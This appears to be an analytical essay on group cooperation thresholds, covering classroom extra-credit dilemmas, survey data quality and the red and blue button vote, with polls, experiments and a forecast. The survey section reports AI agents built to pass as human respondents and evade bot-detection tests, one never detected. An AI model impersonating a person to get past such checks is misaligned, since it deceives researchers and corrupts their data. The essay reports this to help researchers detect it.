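In *Life Itself is One Big Exercise of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Selterman (2015) describes a question he had put to his psychology students at the University of Maryland since 2008. Each student could ask for two or six extra points on their final paper, but if more than 10% of the class asked for six, nobody got any. About 80% of students asked for two, short of the 90% needed. In National Geographic's *What a Simple Psychological Test Reveals About Climate Change*, he writes that only one of the dozens of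 classes he taught in the first eight years got the points.

If each student has a 20% chance of asking for six points, a class of 18 stays within the limit about 10% of the time and a class of 100 only about 0.6% of the time. A forecaster should therefore expect a mostly cooperative crowd to fail almost every time. *Water and the Tragedy of Extra Credit* (Everyday Sociology Blog, 2015) describes another teacher's class of 18 first-generation college students who lived in the same dormitory. The teacher expected them to succeed, but they failed too.

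In 2016 Selterman added the option of asking for zero points, and each student who chose it cancelled one randomly selected request for six. About half of his classes then earned the extra points, some of them without anyone choosing zero. He hadn't assigned classes to the two rules at random, so something else may have contributed to the improvement.

Self-selection is a smaller problem here than in a magazine contest because the whole class gets the question. But the figures are approximate. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *Is this the smartest -- or CRUELEST -- extra credit question ever offered?*, Selterman asked the question for fun and didn't track the results consistently.

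| Contest | Share needed | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma by post | 40% cooperating | 30% |
| Luring Lottery | Nearly all asking for one entry | Just over half |
| Extra-credit question, original rule | 90% asking for two points | About 80% |

The shares needed in the table mean different things. The 40% is the level of cooperation at which cooperators start to do better than they would if everyone defected. The lottery's prize shrank with every entry, and only the classroom question had a fixed limit. In all three cases, a substantial share of people cooperated, but the group still fell short.

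### Automated and careless respondents

AI agents can now pose as people in online surveys. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built one that gave coherent answers and imitated human mouse movements, hesitations and typing errors. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, estimated how common such agents might be. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people surveyed in person. Five tests flagged many of the agents and almost none of the people. The researchers then used those five on seven online platforms.

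The table shows four of the platforms. The last column shows what the cooperation rate among the other respondents could be if a survey reported 50% cooperation and everyone who failed gave the same answer.

| Platform | Failed at least one test | Possible rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 6% | 47% to 53% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 11% | 44% to 56% |
| Qualtrics | 20% | 38% to 62% |
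| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41% | 15% to 85% |

These ranges are worst cases, because the respondents who failed would normally give a mixture of answers. Some of them were probably people who had looked up or pasted their answers, and 2.4% of the people surveyed in person failed too. The true figure could be higher if some agents went undetected. Zhang and colleagues had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their tests, and the tests never detected it. But it cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1.

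Researchers disagree about how serious the threat is. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that for an agent, completing a survey from a link is very different from joining a panel, building a history there and avoiding detection. One of them works for Prolific, and they wrote before Zhang and colleagues published their results in October. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports evidence that most bad data still comes from careless or dishonest people. In one study of Mechanical Turk surveys aimed at Americans, 96% of problematic respondents used Indian English names for objects in pictures.

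People also use AI to help with their own answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. AI help probably matters less for a choice between two buttons, unless people ask the AI which one to press.

Researchers now combine several checks to confirm that participants are human and paying attention. In a trial listed by the AEA RCT Registry (2026), the researchers plan to keep only people who pass Prolific's tests for bots and AI use, score at least 0.7 on Google's reCAPTCHA, pass an attention check and read numbers from a video. They also plan to exclude anyone who correctly answers an obscure mathematics question, because few humans would know the answer. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems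 to human–AI hybrid societies*, warn that publishing such tests helps people build agents that evade them. They add that stricter identity checks may drive away people who value their privacy, which would bring back self-selection.

The platform figures come from surveys that pay respondents, so they don't apply directly to an open poll on a social network. Nobody answers such a poll for money, but it may also lack these checks.

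Even genuine, attentive people often answer inconsistently. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (King and Jenke, 2026) finds that about 25% of people answer differently when they get the same two-option question twice in one survey. If everyone were equally prone to random slips, about 15% of answers would be slips. In a crowd where 80% truly preferred to cooperate, only 71% would then say so. Random slips pull any result towards 50%, which matters when a reported rate is far from that.

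### A checklist for a reported percentage

1. What does the percentage count? It could be people, choices or money. Check whether it includes people who dropped out or didn't answer.
2. What did cooperating cost? If the answers were unpaid, a choice with something at stake may be more selfish. A tiny payment, or a small chance of a larger one, may not make much difference.
3. Did people believe the payment terms? Some respondents think "hypothetical" money might be real.
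4. How did people come to take part? A random sample has a margin of error that a reader can calculate. An open poll can be badly wrong however many people vote.
5. Whose choices left no trace? In the Luring Lottery, the most cooperative readers mostly sent nothing.
6. Could players see a running total, talk to one another or be identified? If so, the rate may not apply to an anonymous game.
7. How did the researchers screen out automated and careless answers? A trustworthy report gives the number of exclusions and the cooperation rate with and without them.
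8. How far is the figure from the share needed for success? An unpaid poll showing 52% is weak evidence that a real crowd would pass a threshold of 50%, while 80% cooperation is a failure if the threshold is 90%.

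## Applying the steps to the red and blue button vote

In polls about the red and blue button vote, most people say they would press blue, although red guarantees their own survival. The usual starting point of 45% is too low for this game, because a player who presses red gains nothing extra when blue wins. But poll respondents aren't risking their lives. After correcting for that and other differences, a reasonable estimate is that slightly under half of the world would press blue in a real vote, with a wide range on either side.

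### The rules and their history

Tim Urban posted the question on 24 April 2026. Everyone in the world privately presses a red or blue button. If more than 50% press blue, everyone survives. If less than 50% do, only the people who pressed red survive. According to Pirate Wires (2026), he later clarified that even toddlers would have to choose, alone and without help.

This wording leaves out a result of exactly 50%, which can happen only if the number of voters is even. The simplest fix is to follow a 2023 version, in which blue loses unless it gets more than 50%. If the only voters are two friends who press different buttons, the tie rule decides whether one of them dies, but it hardly matters in a crowd of 8 billion because a tie is so unlikely.

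Nobody seems to know who invented the question. A Reddit user asked about a red and a blue button in April 2023, but later said he got the idea elsewhere. A Twitter poll later that year used pills instead of buttons, and Konovalov and colleagues report that 65% of more than 68,000 voters chose the blue pill. *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026) credits the poll to the 12-year-old son of the woman who posted it.

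The table shows what would happen to 8 billion people.

| Share pressing blue | Deaths | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 800 million | 90% |
| 49% | 3.92 billion | 51% |
| 51% | 0 | 100% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

Deaths rise with every additional blue press until blue gets a majority, and then fall to zero, so the most people die when blue narrowly loses.

### Why it isn't a prisoner's dilemma

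A player's choice matters in different ways depending on what everyone else does.

| Other people's choices | You press red | You press blue |
|---|---|---|
| Blue has a majority without you | Everyone lives | Everyone lives |
| Blue needs exactly one more press | You live, blue pressers die | Everyone lives |
| Blue needs more than one more press | You live, blue pressers die | You and the other blue pressers die |

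The last row makes red weakly dominant for a player who cares only about surviving. Kreuder's grid has only two cases, a blue majority and a blue minority. It leaves out the middle row, the only one where pressing blue saves anybody.

All-red is a Nash equilibrium because anyone who switched to blue alone would die. Every blue majority is also an equilibrium, because everybody survives and a selfish player gains nothing by switching. A red majority that includes any blue pressers is not an equilibrium, because each blue presser would survive by switching to red. There are billions of equilibria with a blue majority, although Open Forum's *Them or us?* describes pressing red as leading to "the Nash equilibrium".

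These blue equilibria are fragile if players are selfish. Konovalov and colleagues point out that if players make even occasional mistakes, blue is no longer certain to win, so a selfish player does better with red. All-red remains an equilibrium despite such mistakes. A game theorist who had to pick one equilibrium for selfish players would therefore pick all-red, and would have predicted the polls badly.

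The vote has neither of the two features that define a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who presses red when the majority presses blue gets the same outcome as the blue pressers, and everyone survives if all press red, just as they do if all press blue. People die only when some press blue but too few do so to form a majority.

No one dies if everyone presses red or if a majority presses blue, but the blue outcome allows much more error. If everyone means to press red but 1% press blue by mistake, 80 million people die. If everyone means to press blue, nearly half of them can press red by mistake without killing anyone. However, a failed attempt at a blue majority can kill far more people than a nearly unanimous red vote.

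### How many lives a blue press saves

The calculation for an altruist is simplest with 101 people. If exactly 50 of the other 100 press blue, pressing blue gives blue a majority and saves those 50 people. If fewer than 50 do, pressing blue kills you and saves nobody. If you think every number of others pressing blue, from 0 to 100, is equally likely, you have 1 chance in 101 of saving 50 lives and 50 chances in 101 of losing your own. The expected gain and loss are equal, at about half a life each.

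The same balance holds in much larger crowds. As in any threshold vote, the chance of being pivotal is about f(0.5)/N, where f is the player's probability density for the blue share. A pivotal blue press saves about half of the N people, so:

expected lives saved ≈ f(0.5)/N × N/2 = f(0.5)/2

The population cancels out of the expected number of lives saved. The player has to weigh this gain against the risk of dying, which is the chance that blue loses. Blue becomes the better choice once the player values a stranger's life, as a fraction of their own, at more than the risk divided by the expected lives saved.

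In the table, "around 60%" means a normal distribution centred on 60% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| Belief about the blue share | Expected lives saved | Risk of dying | Blue is better if a stranger's life counts for more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100%, all equally likely | 0.5 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 25% to 75%, all equally likely | 1.0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 33% to 83%, all equally likely | 1.0 | 34% | 0.34 |
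| Around 70% | 0.27 | 2% | 0.08 |
| Around 60% | 1.21 | 16% | 0.13 |
| Around 50% | 1.99 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Around 40% | 1.21 | 84% | 0.70 |
| Around 30% | 0.27 | 98% | 3.62 |

With a standard deviation of 10 points, an optimist who expects about 60% to press blue and a pessimist who expects about 40% have the same chance of casting the vote that saves the blue pressers. But the pessimist is five times as likely to die if they press blue, so they need to care much more about strangers to justify it. Even someone who values every life equally should press red if they expect less than about 37% to press blue.

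The shape of a player's belief about the blue share matters as well as its centre. Suppose a player thinks the share will be close to either 20% or 80%, and that both are equally likely. Pressing blue still carries a 50% risk of dying, but the chance of a near-tie is almost zero. Pressing blue therefore saves far less than a millionth of a life on average, and only someone with almost no regard for their own life should do it.

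### The case for red and the replies to it

The usual case for red is that pressing blue puts the player in serious danger and will almost certainly change nothing. If every blue share from 25% to 75% is equally likely, a player who presses blue has a 50% risk of death and only a 1 in 4 billion chance of being pivotal. These odds don't settle the question, because the large crowd that makes the chance of being pivotal tiny also makes the number of lives at stake enormous. Kreuder also notes that the size of the crowd "cuts both ways".

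Choosing red therefore needs a different justification. A player may value a stranger's life at less than half of their own, as most people seem to, since few would accept a 50% risk of death to save one stranger. Or they may refuse to base a life-and-death decision on extremely small probabilities, however much is at stake. Both positions are reasonable, but a player who rejects them can still rationally press blue.

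Kreuder adds that pressing blue could be admirable without being a duty. He compares it with Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who can save a child from drowning in a pond by ruining a pair of shoes. Most people think the passer-by must help. It is much harder to argue that anyone must risk their own life for a tiny chance of helping others, even billions of them.

Some common reasons for pressing blue also look weaker after the calculation. Open Forum lists several, including the worry that family and friends might press blue and the fear that others will find out about a red press and disapprove. If ten people close to a player press blue, a 1 in 4 billion chance of saving them all is negligible compared with a 50% risk of death. Concern for a few particular people is mostly a reason to press red, unless the player's choice is linked to theirs. As for disapproval, the vote is private,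 so nobody should find out who pressed red.

#### Correlated choices

Agarwal argues that a player may have to treat the choice as shared with everyone who reasons similarly. Suppose 1% of the world, or 80 million people, will choose as you do. With the uniform belief from 25% to 75%, this bloc has about a 2% chance of deciding the result and saving nearly 4 billion people. If the bloc presses blue, it therefore saves about 80 million lives on average, while the 50% risk that blue loses means about 40 million expected deaths within the bloc.

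If you treat the bloc's choice as your own, pressing blue now saves 40 million more lives than it loses. Your own risk is still 50%, so even someone who cares very little about strangers should press blue. But the argument for blue depends on how many people you expect to press it. If you expect around 30% to press blue, each member of the bloc saves 0.27 lives and loses 0.98, and a larger bloc means more deaths.

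The argument also assumes that you should count other people's choices that yours doesn't cause. This is also the disputed step in Hofstadter's superrationality. A player who counts only the effects of their own press can agree that similar people will choose alike and still press red.

#### People who press blue by mistake

Many people say they would press blue to protect toddlers, people who misread the question and others who didn't really choose. Suppose 10% of the world presses at random, so that 5% press blue by accident. If everyone else pressed red, 400 million people would die. A blue majority is therefore the only realistic way to save everyone.

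This is a good reason to hope that blue wins, but it gives an individual player less reason to press blue than it seems to, because the calculation already counts accidental blue pressers among the half of humanity that a pivotal press would save. A player who cares only about them, because everyone else took the risk knowingly, would count a pivotal press as saving only 5% of the world. Under the uniform belief, pressing blue then saves a tenth of a life on average, so blue is the better choice only if the player values such a life more than five times as much as their own.

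#### Grief and the world afterwards

Counting families' grief strengthens the case for pressing red only to the extent that players care more about their own families than about other people's. A blue presser who dies may leave behind children, parents or a partner who pressed red. If the player considers their grief as bad as losing another half of a life, the expected loss from pressing blue under the uniform belief rises from 0.5 to 0.75. But the strangers whom a blue press might save have families too. If the player counts their grief in the same proportion, the expected benefit also rises by half, and the required value of a stranger's life stays at 0.5.

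A blue defeat would also harm the survivors. Agarwal mentions that they would have lost people they relied on, and that much of society might break down. If this harmed each survivor by the equivalent of a fifth of a life, the expected benefit of pressing blue would rise from 1 life to 1.2. Surviving would also be less attractive, so a player would risk less by pressing blue. These harms can change a close decision, but the player's estimate of the blue share usually matters more.

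### What the polls found

In Urban's poll, 57.9% chose blue. Pirate Wires reports that MrBeast got nearly the same result from his own audience. The internet personality Aella asked about a version in which blue needed 80% instead of 50%. In her poll, 66.5% chose blue, so in a real vote those people would have died.

| Poll | Blue or equivalent | Red or equivalent | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, pills, 2023 | 65% | 35% | – |
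| Urban, April 2026 | 57.9% | 42.1% | – |
| Aella, 80% threshold | 66.5% | 33.5% | – |
| YouGov, red and blue, May 2026 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| YouGov, purple and yellow, May 2026 | 62% | 24% | 14% |

Blue did better in Aella's poll than in Urban's, although her higher threshold made choosing blue much more dangerous. The higher threshold may have made people more willing to cooperate, as in Alberti and Cartwright's small groups, or her followers may simply differ from his. Nobody assigned voters to the two thresholds at random, so the comparison can't separate these explanations. Open polls also miss everyone who doesn't care to vote, and while Urban's poll was running, he remarked that blue was barely ahead, which may have influenced later voters.

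YouGov's survey is a better guide to what a general population would say. YouGov selected 1,112 American adults from its panel to match the country's adult population and weighted their answers. Some respondents answered "not sure", which they couldn't do in a real vote. If they split evenly between the buttons, blue would get about 72% in the red and blue version, and yellow 69% in the other.

The differences between groups of respondents are much less reliable. In the red and blue version, 75% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans chose blue. College graduates chose it more often than people without a degree (74% vs. 58%), and women more often than men (68% vs. 59%). In the purple and yellow version, the education gap shrank to 3 points and the sex gap to 2. Each version went to only about 550 people, including around 160 Republicans, so chance alone can produce large gaps.

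Aella also tried a version with something at stake. Pirate Wires reports that she chose 10% of the users of her small social network, Glosso, at random. If fewer than half of them picked blue, she would permanently ban those who had. The results were again about the same. Losing an account on a small website is a real but minor loss, and people who know the organiser may not believe that she would carry out the threat.

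### A paid version of the game

The closest controlled experiment is by Konovalov and colleagues, who designed their groups of seven to imitate the 2023 poll. They recruited 98 people on Prolific in June and July 2024. Participants chose between a circle and a triangle instead of two colours, and the researchers varied which shape was cooperative from group to group. Nobody's life was at stake.

In the first round, 68% of participants chose the cooperative option. The rate was 71% when success paid £1 and failure paid nothing, 64% when failure paid 50p, and 71% when success paid £2. Only 14 people played for £2, so the two 71% rates are weak evidence that stakes don't matter. Of all participants, 36% cooperated in all ten rounds and 18% never did.

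Carelessness can't explain these rates, because random error alone would produce at most 50% cooperation. Cooperation also didn't depend on the shapes. The experiment suggests that many people choose blue for reasons unrelated to its colour or the dramatic story.

An altruist faces a similar trade-off in a group of seven and in a world of 8 billion. Suppose each of the other six players has a 70% chance of cooperating. A cooperator then has a 7% chance of losing £1 and a 19% chance of being pivotal, which earns £1 for each of three other cooperators. That chance is worth an average of 56p to those three players combined, so cooperating is better for anyone who values a stranger's pound at more than about 13p. The ratio is almost the same in a world vote with an expected blue share of around 60%.

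Real players may not see it that way. People can easily imagine making the difference in a group of seven, but would find that almost impossible in a world vote. The experiment also can't show how people would act when they could lose their lives instead of £1.

### Wordings that researchers have tested and wordings they haven't

YouGov assigned its two colour schemes at random, so the survey measures the effect of the colours. Support for the cooperative button was 2 points lower when it was yellow instead of blue, and support for the safe button was 5 points higher when it was purple instead of red. Both differences are well within the margin of error, so the colours probably have little effect, though an effect of several points is possible.

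Colours could still matter to some people, since red and blue are the colours of the American parties. The share of Republicans choosing the cooperative button rose from 49% when it was blue to 63% when it was yellow, while the share of Democrats stayed close to 75%. The gap between the parties shrank from 26 points to 10. But the margin of error for that change is about 18 points, and the share of independents choosing the cooperative button fell by 14 points, which party colours don't easily explain.

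The best-known rewording replaces the blue button with a human-sized blender. Everyone chooses whether to step into one, and the blenders don't start if more than half of the world steps in. Many people expect a large majority to stay out, and some who would press the blue button admit they wouldn't step into the blender. Pirate Wires gives a milder rewording, in which nothing happens to people who press red, and people who press blue die unless more than half of the voters press blue.

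These predictions are plausible but still conjecture. No experiment published by December 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to either the button or the blender version. Such an experiment would have to keep the blenders off until everyone had chosen and make staying out an active choice.

If the blender puts people off, it can be reasonable for others to avoid it too. With a standard deviation of 10 points, lowering the expected blue share from 60% to 30% raises the required value of a stranger's life from 0.13 to 3.62. An altruist who expects fewer people to enter the blender than to press the blue button could therefore press blue and stay out of the blender without contradicting themselves.

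### How AI models answer

In the spring of 2026, people also put the question to AI models, whose answers varied with the model and the prompt. Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, which is undated but includes models from that period, recorded 25 blue votes out of 49. Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 Fast are each listed with both answers. Blue got 36 of 45 votes when Opper's prompt warned that a later rewording would make either choice look bad, and 42 of 46 in another Opper poll, where the models also chose how to present the dilemma to others. In an informal test published on 29 April, Pirate Wires got blue from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 and red from Grok and Gemini. Agarwal found that models often leaned towards blue when they answered quickly and towards red when they reasoned at length. By contrast, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defected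 in one-shot social dilemmas, with or without reasoning. These answers are no substitute for a survey of people, and a single answer from a model isn't a good guide to its next one.

### A forecast for a real vote

YouGov's results, with undecided respondents split evenly, and the first round of Konovalov and colleagues' experiment suggest that about 70% of people would press blue if the vote really took place, everyone believed it, and nobody could discuss it beforehand. Game theory gives no single forecast, because selfish players could settle on everyone pressing red or on any blue majority. The usual 45% from public-goods games is a poor starting point because giving in those games costs the player money even when everyone else gives.

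| Step | Change in points | Estimated blue share |
|---|---|---|
| Closest surveys and experiment | – | 70% |
| World population | –3 | 67% |
| Crowd size | 0 | 67% |
| Known threshold of 50% | 0 | 67% |
| Lower expectations of others | –5 | 62% |
| Random and mistaken presses | –1 | 61% |
| Wording | 0 | 61% |
| Risk of death | –15 | 46% |

The 70% comes from Americans and from people recruited on Prolific. Andre and colleagues found less cooperation in poorer countries, so the estimate for a world vote should be slightly lower. Crowd size needs no correction, because a larger crowd doesn't reduce the expected number of lives saved by pressing blue. But nobody has tested the game with more than seven paid players, so the range should be wider. The threshold needs no correction either, because the surveys and the experiment also used a simple majority.

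Expectations are harder to judge. The survey results already reflect the usual pessimism about others that Frankfurt School's *Homo cooperans* (2026) describes, but a real threat of death would give people a new reason to doubt one another. If people expected the blue share to be 10 percentage points lower, the responses of Fischbacher and Gächter's students suggest that it would fall by about 4 to 8 points. Random presses would also pull the blue share slightly towards 50%. If a tenth of the world pressed at random, a blue share of 62% would fall to about 61%.

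The correction for stakes is the largest and the least certain. Real payment lowered giving by about 10 points when Brañas-Garza and colleagues had people divide £5, and about 45% of the finalists studied by van den Assem and colleagues still chose to split jackpots worth thousands of pounds. Death is a far greater loss than missing out on either sum, which suggests a drop of more than 10 points. But pressing blue can also feel like a chance to save billions of people, which no experiment has offered. A drop of 15 points is a judgement, and the true figure could easily be 5 or 30.

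A sensible forecast is that about 45% would press blue, with a range of 25% to 65%. If that is a 90% range, blue has about a one in three chance of winning. If blue lost, an average of about 38% of the world, or roughly 3 billion people, would die. If the stakes lowered the blue share by only 5 points, the forecast would be about 55%, and blue would have about a two in three chance of winning.

Someone who shared the central forecast would save about 1.5 lives on average by pressing blue, but would have a 66% chance of dying. They should press blue if they value a stranger's life at more than about 0.44 of their own, and red if less.
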